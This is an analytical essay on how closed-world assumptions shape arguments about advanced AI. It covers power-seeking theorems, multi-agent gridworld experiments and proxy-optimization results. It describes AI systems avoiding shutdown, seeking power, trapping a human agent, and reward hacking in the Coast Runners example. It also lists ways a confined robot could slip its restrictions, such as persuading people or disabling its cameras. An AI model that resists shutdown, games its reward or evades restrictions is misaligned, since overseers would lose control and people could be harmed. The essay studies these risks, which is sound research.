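# Closed-world assumptions in arguments about advanced AI

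## What a closed-world assumption is and how to test one

A closed-world assumption treats whatever an argument or model does not mention as absent or unchanging. Arguments about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on such assumptions. For most of the field's history there were no powerful AI systems to observe, so researchers reasoned about simplified worlds: one AI with one goal, a fixed stock of resources, and people and laws that stay the same while the AI acts. Some of these arguments conclude that advanced AI would be very dangerous, and others that people could control it by fairly simple means. Either conclusion can depend on what the simplified world leaves out.

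Every model leaves things out, and most omissions are harmless. It is hard to tell which ones affect the conclusion, a problem that logicians and decision theorists faced decades ago.

### Timetables, rivers and small worlds

The term comes from database theory. Raymond Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) describes two ways to answer a question from a database. Under the open-world assumption, the answer is yes if the statement follows from the entries, no if its negation follows, and unknown if neither does. Under the closed-world assumption, a simple positive fact that can't be proved from the entries is taken to be false. In symbols, one reasons from DB ∪ {¬P : DB does not prove P}, where DB is the database and P is any simple positive fact, such as that a given flight connects two given cities. In Reiter's example, someone who finds no entry in an airline's records for Air Canada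 flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse concludes that the flight does not connect them.

The rule saves a lot of work because negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones. Reiter describes a school with four teachers and three students, where four entries record who teaches whom and recording who does not teach whom would take eight more. The rule is safe for a timetable because an airline knows all of its own flights and lists them. Reiter noted that the rule "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented".

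Less obviously, the closed-world rule can also contradict the information it is applied to. If a notice says that a flight leaves from "gate 4 or gate 5", it doesn't prove that the flight leaves from either gate in particular, so the rule denies both and contradicts the notice. Reiter gave the abstract version of this case and showed that it cannot arise in a consistent database whose statements each contain at most one positive claim. Forecasts about AI often have the same structure as the notice. An analyst may have good reason to think that governments would respond to a dangerous AI system without knowing how. Rejecting each particular response as unproven then amounts to assuming that governments would not respond at all.

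Reiter's survey *On Reasoning by Default* discusses the closed-world assumption alongside a related one, the "frame default", which is the assumption that things stay as they were unless something is known to change them. Arguments about AI tend to use the two together, so the wider sense of "closed-world assumption" includes assuming that something stays the same as well as assuming that it is absent.

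Puzzles depend on a similar convention. The AI pioneer John McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, used an old riddle to show how much a problem leaves unstated. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that seats two, and the cannibals will eat the missionaries if they ever outnumber them on either bank. The standard solution takes eleven crossings. McCarthy imagines a solver who proposes walking half a mile upstream and using a bridge, which the riddle doesn't rule out. No list of exclusions could cover every such possibility. If bridges are excluded, the solver suggests a helicopter, and after hearing the intended answer, the solver objects that the boat may leak or that a sea monster may swallow it.

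McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, is a formal rule for conjecturing that the only relevant objects are those whose existence follows from the stated facts and common sense. Unlike in ordinary logic, a new premise can cancel a conclusion reached this way. Learning that there is a bridge upstream, for example, contradicts nothing in the riddle but overturns its solution. McCarthy therefore thought that a puzzle-solver may infer that there is no bridge, while a person on a real riverbank may only guess it. He also doubted that probabilities would help, because people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they even think of bridges or sea monsters. Similarly, a wide margin of error around an AI forecast does not cover possibilities that the forecaster never considered.

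Decisions require a similar narrowing. The statistician Leonard Savage, in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), treated a decision as a choice among acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. Taken to the limit, this would require a person to choose, now, a single policy for every contingency in the rest of their life. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous" and remarked that nobody can plan even a picnic that way. People instead define a "small world" and decide within it.

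Strictly speaking, Savage's small worlds merge possibilities without discarding any. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen can describe the world as "rotten" or "good", and each description covers 2,048 possible states of the full dozen. Savage also thought it useful to drop states outright when a person regards them as virtually impossible. Closed-world assumptions about AI mostly drop states rather than merge them. For example, an argument that includes only one AI leaves out what a second AI might do instead of averaging over it.

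Even merging possibilities can hide differences that matter to a decision. In Savage's example, Jones is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and a thousand dollars. Treating these as three certain pleasures leaves out that the convertible is worth more if he gets to take a vacation in a warm place, and the money is worth more if someone in the family falls ill. Savage could give no general rule for choosing a small world and thought it a matter of judgment and experience. He limited his theory to small worlds, but the economist Ken Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that Savage's successors apply it to every decision. Arguments about AI can also lose their stated limits as people repeat them.

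### The assumptions that recur in arguments about AI

Four closed-world assumptions turn up again and again, and one more often accompanies them.

- Fixed resources: the total amount of matter, energy, money or computing power does not change, so that what one party gains another must lose.
- A single agent: one AI makes choices, and other AIs either do not exist or do nothing of consequence.
- A static environment: people, markets and defenses do not adapt to what the AI does.
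- No new institutions: nobody creates any. An institution is a durable set of rules with some means of enforcement, such as contract law, a regulator or a treaty.
- A complete list of options: the actions that the modeler wrote down are all the actions there are, for the AI and for everyone else.

They overlap somewhat, since a regulator that a government sets up after an accident is both a new institution and a reaction by the environment. The assumption that the list of options is complete is perhaps the easiest to miss, because a decision table looks finished as soon as someone has filled it in. Savage noticed this in an example about breaking a sixth, possibly rotten egg into an omelet. The act "break into bowl" stands for several acts, one of which is to break the egg into the bowl and have toast if it goes wrong. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* contrasts the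 maker of a tin can, who can safely claim that no other design uses less tin, with the maker of a flight control system, who cannot foresee all the conditions in which it will operate. Advanced AI is closer to the flight control system.

These arguments often rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that some means, such as resources and survival, are useful for almost any final goal. For example, a system for proving theorems and a system for selling shoes would both benefit from having more computing power, having more money and not being switched off. Steve Omohundro described the idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a widely cited statement of it in 2012.

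The claim is about what would be useful to a system, and it does not follow that the system will pursue it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that even if survival serves one of an agent's goals, predicting that the agent will protect itself also requires knowing its other goals and how much each weighs. A delivery robot would deliver more parcels if it stopped people from switching it off, but it may give more weight to obeying them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for power-seeking AI as a threat to humanity's existence needs a strong version of the claim, which neither the leading informal defenses nor the formal power-seeking theorems establish. By contrast, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) counts the claim that systems trained by reinforcement learning (training that rewards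 success) seek power as a "felicitous falsehood", a statement true enough to use. It cites evidence and the theory that rewarding success at goals teaches the means to them. That is another inference from usefulness to pursuit, so the conclusion has to rest mostly on the evidence from trained systems.

A system is misaligned when it has goals or behavior that its designers did not intend and would reject, even if it is neither malicious nor incompetent. Designers usually give an AI a proxy, a measurable goal in place of everything they care about, and a capable system can do very well on the proxy in a way that nobody wanted. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an AI rewarded for points drove in circles collecting them and did not finish the race. Misalignment and instrumental convergence together produce the central worry about advanced AI, that a system will have the wrong goal and good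 reasons to gather resources and resist correction. How far such a system would get depends a great deal on its surroundings, so an argument about its success may rely on a closed-world assumption.

### The test and its verdicts

To test whether an argument depends on a closed-world assumption, we first write it out as premises and steps that lead to a conclusion. We then look for the step that needs the assumption. One practical way to find it is to suppose the assumption is false and go through the argument until a step no longer follows. If every step still follows, the argument doesn't depend on the assumption.

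If a step fails, the tester replaces the assumption with a more realistic one, keeps the rest of the argument, and derives the conclusion again. People often skip rederiving the conclusion. For example, a critic points out that the real world has many AIs, or that governments react, and concludes that the argument is refuted, even though the changed premises may lead to the same conclusion or a worse one.

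The verdict on an assumption is the effect that opening it has on the conclusion, and there are five possible verdicts. McCarthy's river puzzle can illustrate them, with the conclusion that a safe crossing needs at least eleven trips and that the danger on the way is the cannibals.

| Verdict | Effect of opening the assumption | An example at the river |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthens | The conclusion holds with more force or in more cases | A current sometimes sweeps the boat back, so the party needs more trips |
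| Weakens | The conclusion holds to a lesser degree or in fewer cases | A boat that seats three lies in the reeds, and five trips are enough |
| Dissolves | The conclusion no longer follows | There is a bridge |
| Redirects | A different conclusion follows | The boat leaks, and the main danger is drowning |
| Leaves unchanged | The same conclusion follows | A fisherman is watching from the bank |

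A test of a closed-world assumption depends heavily on what replaces it. Someone who drops the single-agent assumption by adding a second AI that always sides with humans has only made another, more comforting closed-world assumption.

### Why a false assumption can be harmless

Showing that an assumption is false is not enough to reject an argument that uses it, because the assumption may still be accurate enough where it is applied. Binmore's example is Euclidean geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. A Greek geometer who assumed the earth was flat and measured a triangle in a field would have found a total very close to 180 degrees, even though the earth is round and the angles of a triangle drawn across a large part of it can add up to much more.

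Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) use a rocket to make a similar point in *Extinction Risks from AI*. Alice has built a rocket and expects it to land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss because it is pointed at the Moon's current position and is too slow to get there before the Moon moves away. They want a model to settle the disagreement, but an accurate one may require differential calculus, which neither of them understands. A crude model is enough, even if it gets much else wrong, as long as it includes the directions of the rocket and the Moon, lets the Moon's position change, and gives the time the rocket needs to reach the Moon's original position. A model in which the Moon stands still is useless for judging Bob's argument, even if the rest of it is accurate.

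A model may meet these conditions and still lack something. The better of the two models that Kovarik and colleagues present omits the Moon's diameter, which affects how long a rocket aimed straight at the Moon's center has to arrive before the Moon moves out of its path. The Moon moves at about one kilometer per second and has a radius of some 1,700 kilometers, so the rocket has a little under half an hour. The trip is about 384,000 kilometers and takes days, so the rocket misses. Once the model lets the Moon move, Alice's conclusion no longer follows. The change also suggests a remedy that neither of them mentioned, which is to aim ahead of the Moon.

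Kovarik and colleagues then turn to extinction. Their hypothesis is that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would end in the extinction of humanity, and they take no position on whether it is true. The argument they examine starts from the claim that people cannot specify their values perfectly. An imperfect goal gives a powerful AI reasons to take its surroundings apart, since almost anything can serve as a resource, and humans cannot survive that if it goes far enough. Restrictions will not hold, because the AI can work through people and organizations, make copies of itself, tamper with the restriction, or do something that its designers did not foresee. A model that could help anyone judge this argument has to meet five conditions:

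- Its makers must have tried to represent the real phenomenon with reasonable accuracy. Chess fails as a model of a medieval war.
- The things people care about cannot be basic elements of the model, as they would be if the AI simply chose between an action labeled "help" and one labeled "harm".
- The AI must be able to modify or dismantle virtually any part of its surroundings.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
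- At least one of four things must hold: other agents or powerful processes react flexibly to the AI, the AI can copy itself, the restrictions on it exist inside the environment, or the environment contains dynamics unknown to the designer.

Kovarik and colleagues add a separate condition, solvability, which requires that an outstanding team of experts be able to find a near-optimal strategy for each goal of interest and prove it near-optimal. Some variants of poker meet this condition. The real world doesn't, though it meets all five conditions in the list. A model that isn't solvable can still be used for experiments, but informative experiments may involve building ever more powerful AI. Since each of the five conditions seems to make a model more complex, Kovarik and colleagues worry that nobody could solve a model that met them all, and that present scientific methods may be unable to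 detect the danger, if it is real.

They present this as a conjecture and allow that the problem may split into parts that simpler models can handle. Opening one assumption at a time is an attempt at such a split. However, their conditions do not guarantee an open world. A model with a single agent can meet them if the agent can copy itself, and they do not require growing resources or new institutions. In the argument itself, people and governments appear mostly as means of getting around restrictions or as obstacles to remove. A model for judging whether they could resist effectively would need its own conditions.

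### Reassuring arguments

Omissions can also make AI look safer than it is. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, an essay by Adam Shimi at the AI safety company Conjecture, lists six assumptions that serve much of science and engineering well but may fail for advanced AI. They are that the problem has known bounds, that researchers can observe the phenomenon directly, that they can safely try again after a failure, that its present behavior is a good guide to its future behavior, that they can study it alone or in a simplified setting (which Shimi calls "closedness"), and that it responds to interventions in a straightforward way. The objection to assuming closedness is that a system that optimizes strongly will use whatever the model omits, so the omission can hide the problem at issue. There is a precedent in computer security, where some attacks exploit a processor's power consumption.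 Formal descriptions of a system generally leave this out, so a device can be insecure even when the proof of its security is correct.

Kovarik and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which someone draws a chalk circle around a power-seeking robot and tells it to stay inside. If walking across the line is the only way out, and the robot obeys, the arrangement is safe. That conclusion no longer follows once other options are considered, because the robot could persuade a person to act for it, build a helper out of its own parts, damage its cameras so that it no longer sees the circle, or rub out the chalk.

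Shimi's essay is about errors of this kind, which conceal danger. A reader commenting on it mentions errors in both directions. In McCarthy's riddle, the leak and the sea monster make the crossing worse than it looked, while the bridge makes it easier. An argument that AI is safe therefore has to pass the same test as an argument that it is dangerous.

Conjecture's list also shows a limit of the test, because the assumptions on it can undermine one another. For instance, if nobody can bound the damage from a first failure, nobody can count on trying again. Someone who tests assumptions one at a time may find two of them harmless and miss what happens when both are false, so where one depends on another, it is worth testing them together.

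## Power-seeking theorems with fixed states and a single agent

Examples alone can't establish instrumental convergence, so several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that power is useful for almost any goal. The best-known theorem assumes a single agent and a fixed list of states, and its implications for AI depend on both assumptions.

### POWER and "most reward functions"

A Markov decision process is a model of choice over time. It has a list of states, a list of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes a given action in a given state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, so a reward loses nine tenths of its value per step at γ = 0.1 and one hundredth at γ = 0.99. A policy specifies an action for each state, and an optimal policy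 earns the largest possible expected total of discounted rewards.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used this model to find out whether the worry about power-seeking comes merely from imagining that machines are like people. They defined the power of a state as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals from there, and they write the defined quantity in capitals:

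POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the total reward an optimal policy earns starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for s, and E is the average over a range of possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because an agent can't control which state it is already in. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, so POWER does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

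In the main example, the agent starts at a point with three exits. One leads to shutdown, a state the agent can never leave. The other two lead to separate rooms, and the agent cannot return to the starting point from either. Each room has two spots. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either spot or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one spot and has to step back to it after each visit to the other.

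Suppose that the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent receives a single random reward forever, and that reward averages 1/2. Either spot in the right-hand room has a POWER of 2/3, because the agent can settle in the better of the two spots, and the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3. The left-hand spot where the agent can stay has a POWER of about 0.58 for a very patient agent, because the agent can receive the other spot's reward only every second step.

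These figures depend on the range of reward functions. Someone who is sure that the agent earns rewards only for being shut down would have to assign shutdown the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues deal with this by taking any set of rewards and considering every way of reassigning them to different states. For each reassignment, or permutation, they compare two actions to see which is better. They say that "most reward functions" favor going right over going left if, whatever the starting rewards, at least as many permutations favor right as favor left.

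The proof pairs each reward function that favors the left-hand room with one that favors the right-hand room. The right-hand room contains a copy of everything the agent can do in the left-hand room, under different names, so swapping the rewards of matching states turns a reward function that makes left better into one that makes right better. At least as many reward functions therefore favor right as left, and sometimes more do, because the right-hand room also offers something extra.

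If an agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, only the places where it can end up matter. Suppose it could settle for good in any of four places, one of which is shutdown, and each has a different reward. There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards, and shutdown gets the highest in only six of them. In this sense, most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown. The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man, where most ways of rewarding the game's states favor staying alive, even though few of them resemble the real scoring.

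However, seeking POWER is not always optimal. In another of their examples, going north leads to a choice of three resting places, and going northeast leads more directly to two of the same three. North has higher POWER (3/4 versus 2/3), but northeast is optimal whenever the best resting place is one of the two it reaches, which happens two times out of three.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes, whereas in most real tasks the agent can't observe the full state, and trained systems rarely act optimally. Turner and Tadepalli later relaxed these conditions in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which covers any procedure that chooses according to the expected utility of outcomes, meaning their probability-weighted average value to the agent.

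The theorem is about keeping options open, such as by staying switched on. It does not cover taking resources from other agents, because the model contains none. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they call this an extrapolation and add that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER would disempower others. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* accepts the statement that systems trained by reinforcement learning seek power as true enough to use. That statement omits all of these limits.

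### Opening the list of states

In the example with two rooms, shutdown is a single state. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent can move from any state to any other but never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent can do in either room, so by the same theorem most reward functions favor going there. In the world with four resting places, replacing shutdown with nine dream states would give the agent twelve places to settle, and the best one would be in Dreamland for three quarters of the possible assignments.

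Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers can easily remedy power-seeking by telling their systems about Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the dream states are and value them all about equally. But then the number of states was always a poor guide to what agents would choose, and the fact that shutdown is only one state gives little reason to expect agents to avoid it.

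The best reply is to accept that counting states was a poor guide and argue from the content of the goals. People mostly build AI systems to get things done in the outside world, such as delivering parcels. No parcels arrive while the system is shut down or while it counts sheep, so an agent with that goal has the same reason to avoid both, however large Dreamland is, and Dreamland would fail as a remedy. Survival would be useful because of what the agent's goal is about, regardless of how many reward functions favor survival. This claim is narrower, and supporting it requires evidence about the goals that training produces.

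A more natural change to the list of states makes no difference. Switching off a real machine does not stop the world, so we could replace the shutdown state with a long series of states in which the world continues without the agent's influence. With random rewards, the POWER of being shut down would still be 1/2, because the agent would still have only one possible future and the average of many random rewards is also 1/2. Extra states matter only if the agent can choose among them. Dreamland gives it that choice, so the claim that most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown no longer holds.

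Thorstad also doubts that permutations reveal much about how any particular agent will behave. A person might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces values that favor robbery, but it doesn't follow that this person narrowly avoided having them. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates more permutations that favor crime, but it doesn't make this person any more likely to commit a crime. Likewise, training that is far from perfect might still reliably rule out most permutations of an AI system's values.

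Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that designers try to specify good reward functions, so we should not expect an arbitrary permutation, but they think it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The model can't show whether it is hard, because it takes the rewards as given and does not represent how a system acquires its goals.

Even an agent that seeks POWER may be harmless, since it might do so to save the whales. To show that it threatens humanity, one must also show that it would want enough power to disempower people and would accept that outcome.

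Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares used a different model in 2016 that includes resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) describes the model's world as a set of separate regions among which the agent allocates resources. Fixed rules determine how each region develops and how the resources allocated at one step generate new ones at the next. An agent whose goals concern only some of the regions can have reason to strip the others of resources. This model comes closer to the conjecture about taking resources, but it could represent a population that defended its region or offered to trade only as part of the fixed rules.

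### Adding a second agent

A model used to study harm to others must include more than one agent. Stavrianos, working with Turner, extended POWER to games with several players, each with a randomly drawn goal. A player's POWER is the best result it could achieve if the other players kept their current strategies, averaged over the goals it might have.

Their theorem is about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c. In such a game the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only in a Nash equilibrium, where each player is responding as well as possible to the others. The proof is that the best result each player could achieve is at least as good as the one it does achieve, and the results the players do achieve add up to c.

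Chess between two beginners illustrates the gap. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, c is 0. If both players blunder often enough, either could win by playing well against the other's actual strategy, and their POWER sums to 2. As both improve, these opportunities disappear and the sum falls towards 0. Stavrianos takes this to suggest that power becomes scarcer as agents become more capable, so that one agent's gain increasingly comes at another's expense.

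That conclusion depends on the fixed total, which is itself a closed-world assumption. Stavrianos and Turner state it openly and also consider the opposite extreme, where all players have identical rewards. They suspect that every player could then have as much POWER as in its best case. Relations between people and AI systems could fall anywhere between these extremes, and a constant-sum game excludes trade that benefits both sides.

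Turner has since added a warning to the post. The post treats a reward function as a description of what an agent wants, which Turner now considers a serious misconception. Rewards adjust a system's internal workings during training, and the trained system need not pursue reward. The warning applies equally to the single-agent theorem when people use it to predict what trained systems will do.

In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) study a case between the extremes, in which two agents have unrelated goals. They put a "human" and an "AI" on small grids. The human first learns an optimal policy for each of many random reward functions, without a purposeful AI around. Harris and Suo then freeze those policies, let the AI learn the best response to each, and calculate both agents' POWER in every joint state (each combination of the two positions).

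Harris and Suo began with a three-by-three grid, which gives two agents 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. When the agents had identical rewards, their POWER was also identical, with a correlation of 1. When their rewards were independent, the correlation was about −0.5, so states that gave the AI more POWER tended to give the human less. Harris and Suo call this misalignment by default. With their method of mixing the two cases, the correlation in POWER rose to zero when the correlation between rewards reached about 0.2.

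They then used a maze of 31 cells with junctions, corridors and dead ends. At first the agents could pass through each other and share a cell, which gives 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. A "no-overlap rule" then barred them from sharing a cell, which left 930 joint states. The rewards were independent throughout. The table gives the correlation between the two agents' POWER.

| Planning horizon | Agents can share a cell | No-overlap rule |
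|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The no-overlap rule eases the conflict between short-sighted agents and worsens it between far-sighted ones. A short-sighted agent's POWER depends mainly on its room to move in the next step or two. Standing side by side restricts both agents, so both have more POWER when they are apart. In one pair of states without the rule, the human's POWER is 0.680 when the AI is next to it in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI is farther off at a junction, where the AI has more options. With the rule, the neighboring AI blocks the human's way, and the order reverses, with values of 0.640 and 0.651.

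A far-sighted AI can use the rule against the human. One corner of the maze has a dead-end corridor, and an AI near its entrance can shut the human in. The AI's POWER is highest in exactly the states where it has this option, and the human's POWER is much lower there. The effect appeared quite abruptly as Harris and Suo raised γ above about 0.9. They had not programmed the AI to want to trap the human, so here a simple physical constraint was enough to make confining another agent useful.

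The agents came into conflict even when they could pass through each other because Harris and Suo assign a random reward to each joint state, so the human's reward depends on the AI's position as well as the human's own. If each agent cared only about its own position, then without the no-overlap rule neither could affect the other, and the correlation would be zero. The misalignment by default therefore comes partly from giving both agents arbitrary preferences about each other's position. People do care what others do with the world around them, but those preferences are seldom random.

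The frozen human policy is another closed-world assumption. The human learns a policy before the AI arrives and never revises it, not even to avoid a corridor where the AI can trap the human. Harris and Suo acknowledge this and justify it by arguing that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that people would seem to be standing still. Against any given AI policy, a human who could adapt would do at least as well as the frozen one. But the AI could then adapt too, and the outcome would depend on which of possibly several equilibria they reached. The experiments are most informative about a world in which AI has already outpaced any human response, and much less informative about the period before that.

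Adding a second agent thus gives some support to Turner and colleagues' conjecture, but only where the agents' goals or movements interfere with each other. The argument then depends on how much the agents' interests conflict rather than on how many goals make power useful.

### When power predicts behavior

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow doubts that even an agent with random goals would seek much that deserves to be called power. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices Sia would be more likely than chance to make. Gallow finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping Sia's present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later, but no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement.

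Pursuing something has drawbacks, even when having it would be useful. If Sia, Gallow's hypothetical superintelligence, wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would keep you waiting. Some reply that gathering resources would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about its desires, which were supposed to be unknown.

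Gallow also questions whether having more options is always an advantage. Choosing among more options takes longer, and having more options than others can cause resentment and competition. A model with a single agent cannot represent these social effects. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering humans might itself reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

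However, random desires are a doubtful guide to real systems for much the same reason that permutations are. Gallow's space of desires includes every way of assigning numbers to possible worlds, so some of these desires rate two nearly identical worlds very differently. An AI system trained to deliver parcels probably wouldn't have desires like that. Gallow's results undermine the claim that power-seeking follows from rationality alone, but they can't rule out power-seeking for the kinds of goals that developers train.

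Tarsney defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. In his model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events, and it has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over the final outcomes. If one option offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If that option extends the agent's abilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival usually fits this pattern, because a surviving agent can normally do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed.

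But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. In a version of his example with ten outcomes, the agent can either rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that likes nine of the outcomes and hates the tenth will rule out the tenth, because that guarantees a good result, while boosting an outcome it likes would give it only an 11 in 12 chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome will boost that one, for a chance of 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 9. Unless we know which agent is choosing, we can't rank the two options by power in a way that predicts its choice.

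The difficulty disappears for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For every agent in the model, absolute power is at least as good as any other position, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. An agent with a real chance of getting it may therefore give up a lot and take large risks to do so, unless it expects to do very well without it. Convergence may predict very little in a world with many powerful parties, where nobody can hope for near-total control and trying to get it is dangerous. The prediction is strongest for an AI that could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it take control of the world against all opposition.

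Tarsney leaves open how often one agent's power comes at another's expense. Friends ordering a pizza, for instance, can each have absolute power over it without taking that power from the others, if each would accept any topping that someone else proposed. This is no longer possible once they want different toppings and stop deferring.

Even if convergence is weak in general, it may be strong in particular environments. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, propose to strengthen it by assuming more about the environment. People might constantly destroy and replace AI systems, take the products of their labor and frustrate most of their goals. A desire for survival or power would then be more likely to lead to catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues break the risk into three questions: how likely an AI is to seek power and self-preservation,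 how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. For their purposes, it is enough if the answers lower the probability that humanity succeeds in aligning AI by a few percentage points.

This proposal puts back some of what the theorems leave out, but treating the hostile conditions as fixed would be a mistake. People can partly choose how they treat AI systems, and if bad treatment raises the risk, better treatment should lower it. Allowing for new states and more than one agent therefore weakens the conclusion that advanced AI would seek power over people. It keeps most of its force for an AI that has a realistic chance of near-total control and whose goals concern the outside world and conflict with ours.

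## Optimizing an incomplete goal on a fixed budget

Power-seeking threatens people mainly if an AI's goals conflict with theirs. A common reason to expect conflict is that designers have to use proxies for what they want. Goodhart's law is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of a university department that maximizes its number of publications. Research improves at first, but eventually the department floods the journals with variations of the same paper.

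Taken literally, Goodhart's law is too strong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a correlation between a measure and what people value doesn't show that maximizing one will maximize the other, but it adds that some proxies never become harmful. The effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) describe mathematical results, proved for particular families of distributions, in which optimizing the proxy keeps helping if extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme gaps between proxy and goal. Otherwise, when extreme gaps are more common, optimization can become useless or harmful. Maier and colleagues consider harm a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the gap can grow along any dimension that the proxy leaves out.

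### The model and its two theorems

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) specifies the available choices, which makes its version of the argument easier to test. A human cares about L attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy that depends on only J of them (J < L). The human's utility U rises whenever any attribute rises. A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, determines which states s are possible, and C also rises with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses resources. Each attribute has a minimum. Only the robot changes the world, and it does so gradually, always staying within the constraint and maximizing the proxy in the long run.

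Their Theorem 1 is that if this process settles in some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum. While any unmentioned attribute is above its minimum, the robot can lower it a little, which frees some resources without affecting the proxy, and spend them on an attribute that the proxy does mention. This raises the proxy, so the robot cannot have settled in that state.

The proof relies on the constraint, because the robot gains from lowering an unmentioned attribute only when doing so frees resources for something else. The theorem also doesn't show that the final state is bad, since the minimum might be tolerable.

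Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the final state is bad. The condition is that, for any utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least u is compact. Roughly, going far enough in any direction either violates the resource constraint or makes the world worth less than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when optimizing every incomplete proxy eventually lowers utility to any given level or below, provided that the minimum of an unmentioned attribute is low enough.

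The proviso about the minimum matters a great deal. In an example of Neth's, utility is happiness plus beauty, the constraint is 2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20, and the proxy includes only happiness. If beauty can't fall below 0, the robot ends with happiness and total utility both at about 4.25, slightly better than the total of 4 from starting with 2 of each. If beauty could fall to −10, the robot would push it there to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and utility would end at about −5.7. With a minimum of −100, utility would end near −96.

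Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any utility function that limits how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly do harm even with such a limit. Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Actual Balance and Theorem 1 together imply that maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now.

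Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention the resource constraint in their abstract, but they state the need for a low minimum only with the theorem. Other versions of the argument state neither condition. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Neth quotes, warned that a system optimizing a function of some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Maier and colleagues write that optimization trades arbitrarily large losses in omitted features for arbitrarily small gains in the proxy.

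### What a larger budget changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four scores. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the scores can total at most 100. The following numbers illustrate this setting and assume that no score can fall below zero, since a negative score would also have a positive square and use up part of the budget.

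Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, written (1, 1, 7, 7). This state uses the whole budget and has a utility of 16. The proxy is revenue plus engagement. If these two rise together while the other two fall together, utility climbs to its maximum of 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5), then falls back to 16 at (7, 7, 1, 1). The system continues to about (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), where utility is 14.1. On this last stretch, it gives up a combined two points of diversity and well-being to gain about 0.14 points of revenue and engagement.

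If the budget is not fixed and the squares can total 400, the system ends at about (14.1, 14.1, 0, 0), worth 28.3, which is much better than the original 16. A budget of 128 would be enough to break even. Diversity and well-being still fall to zero, as Theorem 1 requires, but the extra revenue and engagement make up for the loss.

This depends on adding the scores. If utility is instead the smallest of the four scores, it starts at 1 and ends at 0, however large the budget is.

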